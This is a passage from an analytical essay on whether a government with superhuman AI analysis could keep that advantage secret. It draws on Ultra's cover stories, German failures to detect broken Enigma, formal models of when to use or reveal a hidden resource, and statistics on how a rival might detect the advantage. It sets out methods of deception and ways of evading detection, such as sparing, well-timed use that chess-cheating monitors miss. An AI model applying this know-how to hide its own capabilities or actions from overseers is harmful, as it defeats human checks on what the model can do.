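Small gains can also add up. A gain of 1 per cent of the stakes in each of 300 similar decisions is worth three times the stakes of any one of them, and no single decision would need to look strange. But a government could take many years to make 300 important decisions, and the holder's lead would have to last that long. A holder that needed to win a particular war or crisis could not rely on many small gains, and would have to hope that its rivals settled on the wrong explanation for its success.

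## How was Ultra kept hidden, and what nearly gave it away?

The Allies used Ultra for most of the Second World War without losing it, and Britain did not admit to it until 1974. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England produced most of this intelligence by deciphering messages that German forces had sent using a cipher machine called Enigma. German officers suspected several times that their messages were being read. Each time they investigated, decided that Enigma was secure and blamed something else. The Allies' secrecy rules helped protect Ultra, but so did German mistakes that the Allies could not have counted on.

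### Few readers and an invented spy

NSA's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a declassified account of the wartime rules, shows how few people were meant to see Ultra. In Washington and London it went only to staff officers whose department head considered it vital to their work, and these officers had to take a special oath. In the field it normally went no lower than the headquarters of an army, a force of several corps. Its regular readers there were the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior officers for intelligence and operations. A commander could add others, and the US Third Army gave it to two more intelligence officers.

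Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to the main headquarters, received the reports in their own secure ciphers. A liaison officer typically showed the commander a summary, waited while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. People who read the reports were not allowed to go anywhere they might be captured.

French units under American command did not receive Ultra itself, though American officers sometimes passed them disguised information from it. Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bomber force, was treated similarly. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that Harris dismissed orders to bomb oil plants as a distraction because he did not know that his superiors were reading German reports of the damage.

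The British also gave the intelligence a false source. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of both sides' codebreaking, reports often credited it to "Boniface", an imaginary agent in German command offices. A German who got hold of such a report would have looked for a traitor rather than a broken cipher.

### A second source before an attack

Commanders could act on Ultra only if they could plausibly have learned the same thing from another source. They usually sent a reconnaissance flight before attacking. The NSA account lists other methods, such as attributing the information to a real or invented prisoner or secret agent. Written orders could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured the orders.

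The attacks on ships supplying German and Italian forces in North Africa show how this worked. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley Park broke an Italian cipher used for Mediterranean shipping, according to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992). Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park and edited the British official history of wartime intelligence, credits the decrypts with raising losses from 20 to 50 per cent of the supply ships that sailed, before and during a British offensive that November.

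When a decrypt revealed a convoy's movements, the British sent aircraft or submarines to make it look as though they had found it by searching. Axis forces saw the searchers or heard their radio messages, and concluded that ordinary reconnaissance had located the ships. The British also sent two or three more flights to search other areas, so that their own crews would not wonder why a single flight always succeeded. The Axis came to believe that the Allies had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when they had 25.

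Sometimes there was no time for a search. The British once sank five ships that had sailed from Naples, using only Ultra to locate them. They reportedly then sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary spy in the city, intending the Germans to intercept it.

### Was Coventry sacrificed?

In the Atlantic, the Allies often delayed an attack on a U-boat (a German submarine) until they had a cover story. Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the Special Liaison Units, claimed in his 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* that Prime Minister Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 rather than reveal that he had been warned.

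Most of the evidence is against him. Decrypts had revealed that a major raid was coming, but not which of three possible targets, including London and Coventry, it would hit. The British identified Coventry only late that afternoon, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers. They tried countermeasures, which failed. Churchill had set out for the country that day, but turned back when told that London might be the target, and watched for the raid from the Air Ministry roof. He would hardly have done this if he had known the bombers were going to Coventry.

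R. V. Jones, the government scientist who had worked on the beams, and the intelligence veterans Ralph Bennett and Peter Calvocoressi all rejected Winterbotham's account. Hinsley finds "no substance" in claims that Ultra had any value during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign against Britain. These men had reasons to defend their wartime colleagues, but Churchill's return to London supports their view.

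### The ambush at Cape Verde

In September 1941 the submarine U-111 radioed to arrange for U-boats to meet and refuel at a bay in the Cape Verde Islands, off West Africa. Bletchley Park was then reading U-boat messages about 41 hours after the Germans sent them. On 27 September a British submarine appeared at the bay and surprised U-111 and U-67. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, warned the Naval War Staff that the British must have got into his ciphers or had help from a traitor, according to a Naval Submarine League digest of a 1985 article.

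Dönitz had already noticed that convoys were avoiding his patrols. Hinsley reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, but only 120,000 a month in the second half of the year, after Bletchley Park had broken the naval cipher. The German navy's inquiry, which finished on 24 October, examined four suspicious cases.

| What looked suspicious | How the staff explained it |
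|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September showed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there | The boats had used their radios west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde meeting | One submarine did not look like a trap, and was probably checking likely supply points |
| The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, perhaps with their Enigma machines | The crews had time to destroy the most important code books |
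| A British order of 17 September seemed to route ships around U-boat patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance, direction-finding and good staff work could account for it |

Direction-finding means locating a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places. The British were good at it, and Allied spies were reporting on German ships, so each of these explanations was plausible. But the staff looked for the most likely cause of each case separately. This favours familiar explanations, because four coincidences may each be believable even when it is hard to believe that all four happened.

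Although the inquiry cleared the navy's old cipher, it led the navy to tighten security. The navy limited Triton, a new U-boat cipher it was already introducing, to eight naval commands and six flotillas. In February 1942 the U-boats also began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. After these changes, Bletchley Park could not read U-boat messages until December, so the Allies went ten months without their best source on the U-boats.

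### A warning from Washington

The Allies became able to read the cipher again, and the U-boats suffered such heavy losses in May 1943 that Dönitz withdrew most of them from the North Atlantic. He concentrated on countering Allied radar. This was partly sensible, because Hinsley credits the Allied victory to better radar, direction-finding equipment on escort ships and longer air patrols as well as to Ultra. Ultra made these other measures more effective by showing where to use them.

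That August the Germans found a pattern that was harder to explain. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified internal NSA history, Allied forces had recently visited every one of the U-boats' meeting places at sea. The Allies had usually sent an aircraft before attacking a U-boat, but they had been less careful about these meetings.

In the same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from a source in the US Navy Department. It said the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months, and added, "All commands are read." Chris Intel Corner's *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), a blog post based on archive documents, reproduces the message.

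The navy's security experts replied that the Allies could not be reading its messages continuously, but might have taken cipher papers from a sunken U-boat. They therefore ordered operators to alter the settings with a secret keyword. This was a weak precaution even against captured papers, because an enemy who had the old settings would need to try only 8 rotor orders and 26 plug arrangements, compared with 336 orders and about 140 trillion arrangements without them.

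The last major scare came in March 1944, when the Allies sank a submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting in the Indian Ocean, with no obvious cover story for how they had found them. Some Allied officers thought the secret was lost. According to the Naval Submarine League, Dönitz again accepted direction-finding as the explanation. Meyer adds that the German navy began giving each U-boat its own settings. Chris Intel Corner dates these individual keys to late 1944 and says they again made the messages harder to read.

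### Why the inquiries cleared Enigma

The German army had better evidence than the navy. In late 1939, after conquering Poland, it obtained proof, including deciphered German messages, that the Poles had been reading Enigma before the war. German experts concluded that an attack on one weakness in the system would need a special machine or a long job on punch-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had used either. The Poles had built such a machine. The Germans corrected the weakness and stopped worrying.

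Later an Allied prisoner mentioned a very large joint "park" of punch-card machines. Meyer thinks this was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up.

Rivalry and secrecy kept the Germans from putting the clues together. An army official who disliked his counterpart at the armed forces' high command would not show him the Polish documents. The navy apparently never learned of the Polish success, and the high command never learned of the warning from Washington. Meyer blames the second failure on a 1940 order by Hitler that restricted access to secrets. The Allies also restricted access, but they had people whose job was to look for weaknesses in their own ciphers.

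The investigators also trusted Enigma's enormous number of possible settings. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics LED the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, attributes this trust to their neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines. A large number of settings gives little protection if a codebreaker can guess part of the message. German forces sometimes sent the same text in several ciphers, so breaking one gave Bletchley Park a good guess for the next. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), an essay drawing on historians' work, reports that the inquiries never tested Enigma on real radio traffic, where they might have noticed such habits.

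In 1944 the navy asked a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study the problem properly. He showed that someone who correctly guessed a short stretch of a message could recover the settings. Chris Intel Corner gives the length as 25 letters and Meyer as 50. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late to help.

The Germans also expected that if the Allies had broken Enigma, the British messages they could read would show signs of it. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still used this argument in 1970 to deny that the Allies had regularly read Enigma. He also thought the Allies would have boasted about such a success after the war. The British messages that the Germans read did contain suspiciously good information about U-boats, but the Allies sent the decrypts themselves only in their most secure ciphers.

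Meyer argues that the secret's survival does not prove that the secrecy rules were effective, since the Germans had evidence of the Polish success from 1939 and many later clues. The Germans did not find the cause of the leaks, but they acted on their suspicions in ways that reduced what the Allies could learn. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer banned sending operational orders by radio, and before the Ardennes offensive of 1944 the army sent its orders by courier.

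### How the Allies found a leak of their own

The Axis powers had a similar success against the Americans. In September 1941 Italian spies copied the American military attachés' "Black Code" from the US embassy in Rome. The Italians gave the Germans some of the deciphered messages but not the code itself, which the Germans then broke on their own. Hinsley dates the German success to January through June 1942, though other accounts say it began in mid-December 1941.

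The most valuable messages sent in the code came from Colonel Bonner Fellers, the attaché in Cairo, who reported on British strength, equipment and convoys. The Germans called him "the good source". Erwin Rommel, their commander in North Africa, had Fellers's reports while he drove the British back towards Egypt. Rommel's victories had other causes too, so the British could not easily have deduced the leak from their defeats.

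In June 1942 the British told Washington that the code was compromised. The usual explanation is that Bletchley Park, which by then was reading German army messages in about a day, found American information in them. Colonel Alfred McCormack, an American intelligence officer, at first suspected that the British were reading the code themselves. But the US Army quickly sent a secure cipher machine to Cairo, and the leak ended on 29 June when Fellers began using it.

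An ally who could read the thief's messages saved the victim, but defeats alone could also prompt a useful review. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and replaced it in June. Although they were the better-organised side, they had taken a long time to fix the problem. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, reports that German codebreakers had found the locations of up to 60 per cent of North Atlantic convoys between 1940 and 1943.

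### How far the comparison with AI goes

A government with superhuman AI could borrow some of Ultra's rules, such as showing assessments to only a few ministers and generals. It might also need far fewer staff than the 13,000 people who worked at America's two main codebreaking centres. But any official who wasn't told about the AI might resist good advice, as Harris did, because he didn't know what it was based on.

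Cover stories might be easier to find, because the holder's conclusions would come from evidence that others could also have noticed. In the mobilisation example, the holder could credit a sharp-eyed analyst who had been following railway timetables, without needing to invent a spy or send an aircraft.

The AI's mistakes might also help hide it. The Germans became suspicious in August 1943 because the Allies turned up at every meeting place. If the holder's predictions were right only 88 per cent of the time, some of its forces would go to the wrong place, as they would with ordinary intelligence. Too many successes could still attract attention, but the German inquiries show that a rival can notice the pattern and misidentify its cause for years.

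The comparison is weaker once a rival finds the cause. Ultra depended largely on one family of cipher machines, and the Germans had a simple remedy in a new reflector, the part that sends the current back through the rotors, which operators could rewire. Meyer lists it among several improvements that could have ended the Allied success, but the navy never introduced it and the air force used it incorrectly. A rival would have no such single remedy against superior analysis, so the side that had it would have less need for caution than the Allies did.

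Ultra was also more reliable than an AI's inferences are likely to be, because it often gave the Allies the enemy's own words. A commander who read a deciphered order could usually be sure that a German headquarters had sent it. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, Ultra helped the Allies estimate the number, identity and position of 58 German divisions, and Hinsley finds only two errors that mattered in the fighting. Good information did not guarantee success, however, and the British lost Crete in 1941 despite having the German plan of attack.

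An AI that infers an order from fuel deliveries and hospital purchases may be wrong, which makes a false source more dangerous than it was for Ultra. An officer who thought a decrypt came from Boniface was misled about its origin, but the information was still the enemy's own. A minister who believes that an AI's estimate came from a spy in the president's office may treat a guess as something the president said. She also won't know to ask how often the system has been right about similar crises.

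## When is a hidden advantage worth using or revealing?

A government that can use an advantage without exposing it has no reason to save it for a crisis. If each use might expose the advantage, the government should wait until enough is at stake to justify the risk. Using superhuman analysis is probably less likely to expose it than using a broken cipher, though not for every decision. Revealing the advantage can also help, because it can deter only opponents who know about it, but it is hard for a government to prove that its judgment is better.

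### When to risk a surprise

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as the same problem. Each lets its owner surprise an opponent, but using it may reveal how the owner did it. The owner must decide whether to risk the resource now or save it for a more important event that may never come.

Axelrod illustrates the problem with a die. The average winnings he gives match a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and, on stopping, collects $3 times the number showing. A player who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. One who waits for a 3 or higher makes $8.25, the highest possible average. One who holds out for a 6 loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, costing $21, to win $18.

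Leaders may therefore be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are high, because an opponent that has been predictable in small matters may have been saving its surprises for a large one.

### A model of use and survival

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applied the idea to secret ways into an opponent's computers, which stop working if the opponent finds and repairs the flaw they rely on. Each year the owner of such a resource sees the stakes, s, which measure how much there is to gain in the current situation. It knows only how likely each level of future stakes is. It chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever s is at least T. G(T) is its average gain when it uses the resource.

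The resource's stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work then if the owner doesn't use it now. The discount factor, w, converts next year's gains into their value today, so if w is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and keeps a chance S of having a resource worth V next year, which is worth wSV today. If they don't, the owner gains nothing this year and its future prospects are worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the resource's value:

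V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V is on both sides because the owner will face the same choice next year. Solving for it gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per year. The denominator is the fraction of the value lost each year. Its first part, 1 − wP, comes from discounting and from the chance that the resource stops working even if it isn't used, and its second part is the extra risk from using it.

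As an example, let the stakes be equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and let w and P both be 0.9. If using the resource halves its chance of survival, S is 0.45. An owner who waits for stakes of 3 or more will act in four years out of six and gain an average of 4.5 each time, or 3 per year. The denominator is 0.19 plus 0.27, so the resource is worth 3 divided by 0.46, or about 6.5. If use adds no risk, S is 0.9 and the denominator is just 0.19. Using the resource every year then gains an average of 3.5 per year, so the resource is worth 3.5 divided by 0.19, or about 18.4.

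| Lowest stakes at which the owner acts | Value if use halves survival (S = 0.45) | Value if use adds no risk (S = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

Under the best policy, the owner uses the resource only when the stakes exceed the future value lost by using it, which is w × (P − S) × V. When use halves the chance of survival, the loss is about 2.6, so the owner should use the resource for stakes of 3 but not for stakes of 2. When use adds no risk, the loss is zero, and the owner should use the resource however small the stakes are.

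Stealth and Persistence both make a resource more valuable, but Persistence is a reason to wait and Stealth is a reason to use the resource often. Waiting also makes more sense when a few events matter far more than the rest. Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If each use halves the resource's chance of surviving, its owner should wait for 16 or 32. If use adds no risk, the owner should act every time, even with these stakes.

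### Quiet and conspicuous uses

If a holder's AI analysis leaves few traces, its Stealth is almost as high as its Persistence, and under the model the holder should use it on nearly everything. The holder would consult it about fishing quotas and junior ministers as well as wars, without the rationing that protected Ultra.

However, the risk comes mostly from what the holder does with the analysis. In the mobilisation example, quietly filling fuel depots in response to the AI's warning might add no risk, while moving two brigades a week before anyone else reacts might halve the chance of keeping the advantage.

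In the model, the hidden advantage is worth 18.4 to a holder that normally uses its AI without risk. If the holder then meets a situation where only a conspicuous move would help, making that move reduces the advantage's future value by 0.9 × 0.45 × 18.4, or about 7.5. This loss is more than the highest stakes on the die, so the holder should not act even on a 6. A holder whose every use was risky would act on a 3, because it would have less to lose. With the doubling stakes, the same calculation gives the first holder a loss of about 22, so it should make the conspicuous move only when the stakes are 32. A government might therefore consult its AI every day and still not act on the advice in a fairly serious crisis.

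The case for quiet, constant use is stronger if the lead will not last. Axelrod notes that when a resource can expire over time, a long peace gives its owner a reason to exploit it before anything important happens, for example to influence an opponent's military spending. Software flaws can last for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years. A lead in AI probably expires faster, because rivals are trying to build the same thing. If Persistence is only 0.5 and use still halves survival, using the resource every year is worth about 4.5, and no other threshold gives a noticeably higher value.

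### Where the model breaks down

The assumption of Constant Stealth fits intelligence analysis worst. A rival can dismiss one well-timed decision as luck but may not dismiss the twentieth, so the risk of exposure could rise with each success. Suppose that in the die example the first three uses add no risk and each later use halves the chance that the advantage survives. The advantage is then worth about 12.3 at the start, two-thirds of what it would be worth if use were always safe. The holder should also pass up stakes of 1 from the beginning, even though acting on them would be safe that year, because it has only three safe uses.

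The holder can also influence its own Stealth. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models a state that learns about foreign agents from their earlier activities, and agents who hold back to make discovery less likely. A holder could similarly act on its AI's advice a few days late, gaining less each time in return for more years of use.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev don't explicitly include losses. One example is the alleged American bugging of German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries when it became public. They also consider stakes too vague to guide anyone, since people in a polarised political climate call every situation high-stakes.

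Their own model subtracts losses from gains to find the best date to start. If gains and losses stay constant or decay steadily, the owner should start immediately when the expected total is positive and never when it is negative, because waiting brings no better opportunity. They also simulate gains that rise and fall at random, but they choose the best date in each simulation after seeing how it turned out, which a government can't do.

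An AI adviser's mistakes also cause losses. If these losses were always the same fraction of the stakes, the best threshold for acting would stay the same, because the gain from acting and the value of waiting would shrink in proportion. The threshold changes if the AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest, which is plausible because the holder will have had few major crises to test it on. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the related point that secret weapons tend to underperform if nobody has practised with them under realistic conditions.

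In the model a resource either works or doesn't, whereas a lead in analysis can shrink gradually as the rival's own AI improves. A rival that builds a good system also learns what such systems can do, and may then recognise that the holder's successes came from AI. Axelrod and Iliev leave contests in which both sides have such resources to future work. The stakes are also beyond the holder's control in these models, but an AI that helped settle a dispute early would lower them.

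The historical cases are a fairly weak test of the model. The Stuxnet worm, which disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, depended on four previously unknown software flaws, so its Persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice is to use such a weapon immediately, as Stuxnet's owners apparently did.

Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early in 2010, when it cut off rare-earth exports after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. China supplied 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. The criticism seems fair, but Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, Stealth and Persistence of each case after the event. Paulson and Griffin claim that their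 rather different model fits the same cases, so the cases do little to show which model is better.

### The case for revealing it

A hidden advantage can cause a war that a known one would have prevented. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, as in the earlier example, but each would lose only 10 by fighting. The rival thinks each side has an even chance of winning, so it values war at 40 and will not accept less. But better analysis has raised the chance of the state with the hidden advantage to 75 per cent, so that state values war at 65. No split of the territory can satisfy both. If the rival knew the true odds, it would value war at only 15, and the two could make a deal that gave the stronger state most of the territory.

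Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines when states should reveal "clandestine capabilities", which lose much of their value once an opponent knows about them. Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal them. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in a long peacetime competition the political gain from revealing a capability can outweigh the military loss, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the opponent could respond.

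Long explains the reasoning in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview. A state can reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same thing, especially if the opponent would need years to counter it. It should keep a capability secret for as long as it can if it has no substitute and the opponent could easily counter it. In a major war it should use what it has. Long is doubtful about revealing secrets in a crisis, because the opponent can back down, repair its weaknesses and raise the dispute again two years later.

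In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more favourable to revealing secrets in a crisis. They derive three reasons to do so from a formal model: to replace direct military pressure, to restrain an opponent who is taking dangerous risks, and to make up for setbacks in another war. Long's objection has less force against superhuman analysis, because the opponent has no single weakness to repair. But governments have the most reason to bluff in a crisis, so that is when an opponent should doubt their claims most.

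The main evidence for Green and Long's argument comes from the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines and had few other sources of warning that the Soviets were preparing for a major war. It expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure easily if they learned of the tracking, so it guarded the secret closely. John Walker and other spies in the US Navy revealed it to the Soviets, though not to the public. The Soviets built missiles with a longer range and kept the submarines near home, where their own forces could protect them.

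The United States spent years recovering some of its ability to find Soviet submarines. In the 1980s American admirals spoke about this ability much more openly, including to Congress, because they now believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The change from secrecy to openness fits the theory well. It's harder to say what the openness achieved. Long thinks it was fairly effective, but he is judging his own argument, and the Soviets had already moved their submarines because of what the spies told them. We can't tell from one case how the Soviets would have behaved if the admirals had kept quiet.

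A smaller example is closer to intelligence analysis. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to expose Soviet lies about the incident. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the United States lost little by the disclosure, because the intercepts were useful but not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces would probably have resisted an expensive change to their procedures.

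The answers to Green and Long's two questions are mixed for superhuman analysis. The rival has no quick way to counter it, which favours revealing it, but the holder may have no other advantage like it, which favours secrecy. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a response to Green and Long, Allison and Herzog (2020) raised the danger that technology will spread to other states. For AI, this may be a bigger danger than countermeasures. A rival that cannot counter the holder's system could still try to copy it. Revealing the system would prove to the rival and to other governments that superhuman analysis is possible, which would help the rival's engineers win funding to copy it.

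Disclosure gives up less if the lead is about to end anyway. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that leaders ask, among other things, how quickly they can take the next step in the competition. A holder with a much better model almost ready could reveal the old one, gain whatever deterrence it offers, and keep the new one secret.

### Proving a claim to better judgment

Green and Long describe three options for the owner of a secret capability. If the owner says nothing, the capability deters nobody. If the owner claims to have it but offers no proof, the opponent may not believe the claim. If the owner demonstrates it, the opponent may learn how to defeat it.

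Better analysis is also harder to reveal because a government has so little to display. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. An AI model's abilities are even less visible.

Rivals also have good reason to distrust claims about secret technology. Mahnken suggests that the United States could hint at breakthroughs that don't exist to confuse its competitors and weaken their confidence. If governments follow this advice, a true announcement will sound like a bluff. Mahnken also wants American analysts to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that seem "too good to be true".

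The holder could offer proof by giving the rival sealed forecasts and opening them after the events. If it sealed 20 forecasts on questions that good analysts consider even bets, a guesser would get at least 17 right only about once in 780 attempts. The rival would have to be sure that the holder hadn't secretly discarded other sealed forecasts. It would also have to rule out spies and broken ciphers, since the forecasts would show that the holder knew what was coming but not how it knew.

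A state that plans a surprise attack has reason to hesitate if it believes the other side can see it coming, and it may not matter whether it attributes that foresight to AI, a spy or a broken cipher. But if it goes looking for a spy or a broken cipher, the holder of the AI could still lose real sources. The holder could prove that the foresight came from AI by entering the system in a public forecasting tournament, where everyone works from the same information, but every other government would then see how far ahead the holder was.

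Hiding the method while showing the results has worked before, at least for a time. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false information about how the technology worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter it.

Companies may reveal information for reasons unrelated to deterrence. Chapman (2025) warns in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?* that new defence firms may undermine deterrence by saying too much. A laboratory with the advantage would face similar pressure to impress customers and investors, though it could impress them with a weaker model than its best.

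Intelligence agencies have recently done the reverse of what the Americans did with stealth. The CIA, for example, has publicized its use of AI without showing how good the results are. This may help the agency recruit engineers and defend its budget, but it is unlikely to deter anyone, because an agency with a mediocre system could make the same announcement.

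## Could a rival infer the advantage from a record of success?

A rival that only counted the holder's successes would probably have to wait decades for enough comparable decisions. Even with a convincing record, it could not tell whether the holder had a superhuman AI or a well-placed spy. It could learn more by looking at what kinds of things the holder gets right, or by planting a false clue and watching for a reaction. Both methods can fail, and a rival looking hard for a hidden advantage may also wrongly conclude that one exists.

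### What the rival might notice

Four changes in a government's behaviour could suggest that it is getting better analysis, but each has ordinary explanations.

| What the rival sees | How better analysis could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations before any public warning | The AI finds signs of an attack in data that others also have | A spy, an ally's tip, a planned exercise or a nervous minister |
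| Offers just above the least the other side would accept | The AI estimates the other side's private limit | A bugged delegation, a talkative negotiator or a lucky guess |
| Fewer costly errors | The AI steers leaders away from bad bets | Luck, quieter times, better officials or more caution |
| A sudden loss of interest in hedging | The AI makes leaders confident about which outcome to expect | Budget cuts, a new leader, a secret deal or plain overconfidence |

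Hedging here means paying to prepare for several outcomes at once. In the mobilisation example, a government that cannot tell an attack from an exercise might charter ships for an evacuation while continuing trade talks with the mobilising state. If it cancels the ships overnight, it may have learned that no attack is coming, or its finance ministry may have refused to pay. Some governments always gamble on a single outcome, so a rival can learn much only from a change in how a government hedges.

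A state that receives an offer suspiciously close to the least it would accept is in the best position to notice, because only its own leaders know that minimum. Other governments see only that the two sides reached a deal.

A lack of errors is harder to spot than an early troop movement. If a government makes an average of three costly errors a decade, and they occur independently, it will go five years without one about 22 per cent of the time.

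A rival might also find signs outside the government's decisions, such as unusual trading profits or a talkative employee. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to learn how capable a secret AI project is.

### How many decisions it would take

Suppose that a government's ordinary decisions succeed 60 per cent of the time and its AI-assisted ones 75 per cent. The rival wants at most a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an ordinary government, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one with AI. If p₀ is the ordinary success rate and p₁ the assisted one, the number of decisions it needs is approximately:

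n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real advantage. With success rates of 0.60 for an ordinary government and 0.75 for an AI-assisted one, the rival would need to observe about 61 decisions (n). The ordinary government would succeed in about 37 of them and the AI-assisted one in about 46. The rival would become suspicious at roughly 43 successes.

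If the holder uses its AI in only one decision in three, its visible success rate falls to 65 per cent, and the rival needs about 583 decisions to detect the advantage. The number of decisions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in success rates, so a gap one-third as large requires about nine times as many.

Both figures assume the rival knows the ordinary success rate exactly. If the rival had to estimate that rate from the holder's earlier record, it would need about 120 decisions from before the holder began using the AI and about 120 from after. It would also need to know when that change happened.

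The holder can use the AI less often without losing two-thirds of the benefit. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two evenly matched chess programs of modest strength play each other while a third, stronger than the world champion, occasionally chose a move for White. Without help, White averaged 0.51 points per game, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed move raised the average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Help on five randomly chosen moves raised it only to 0.585, so nearly all the gain came from choosing the right moment.

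Sparing use is also hard to detect. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) simulated players who secretly took a program's advice on the hardest positions, and tried to catch them from the quality of their moves over 40 games. They had almost no chance of catching players who took help on five or fewer of a game's 40 moves, but caught 79 per cent of those who took it on 12 and all who took it on 20. Keren's players were much weaker than those Turk and Polson had in mind, so the results can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that a careful cheat could keep much of the benefit with little risk of being caught.

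A government secretly using AI would be harder to catch than a chess player doing the same. A chess monitor can grade every move against a strong program, but there is no agreed way to grade a foreign ministry's decisions. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI, so a rival may not know which decisions to grade.

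Comparing performance on easy and hard problems, an idea from the chess work, might still help. Honest players make more mistakes as positions get harder, while players with secret help may do best in difficult ones. Turk and Polson simulated cheats whose average accuracy exactly matched honest players'. A test based on averages did no better than chance at telling them apart, but a monitor that looked at timing caught 61 per cent of the cheats over 40 games. A rival could check whether the holder judges best on the problems that everyone else finds hardest. It would have to rate each problem's difficulty before it knew the outcome, and a government with no hidden advantage might show the same pattern if it gave its hardest problems to its best people.

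### Why comparable decisions are so few

A match of 40 chess games gives a monitor 1,600 moves to examine. Governments face far fewer major crises, and no two are alike. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett studied "extended deterrence", in which one state tries to protect another from attack. They tested their model on 54 cases from several countries between 1900 and 1980. The rival in the example needs 61 cases, all from one government and all while that government's advantage is still secret.

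Experts may not agree on how a crisis turned out either. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) describes a dispute over a later version of the same data. Huth and Russett counted 58 crises and judged that deterrent threats had worked in 34 of them. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the cases and found at most two successes. The two pairs of scholars agreed on what deterrence meant but disagreed about how to tell whether a state had seriously intended to attack. Huth and Russett judged intent from public statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence. A rival trying to assess the holder's recent decisions would not have such documents.

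Fearon argues that the dispute goes beyond how to label the cases, because states choose which crises to enter. A state that challenges a defender known to be resolute probably wants the prize very badly. The defender's threats against such a state are therefore more likely to fail, even though they are more credible than most. If so, a defender's record in open crises is weak evidence of how many challenges it prevented.

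The same effect could hide superhuman analysis. Suppose a government faces 60 easy disputes, of which it wins 80 per cent, and 40 hard ones, of which it wins 30 per cent. It wins 60 of the 100. With AI, it settles 50 of the easy disputes before anyone else hears of them. It then wins nine of the other ten easy disputes (90 per cent) and 18 of the hard ones (45 per cent). It has done better on both kinds, but a rival sees only 27 wins in 50 disputes and concludes that the government's success rate has fallen from 60 to 54 per cent.

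### Streaks that people notice afterwards

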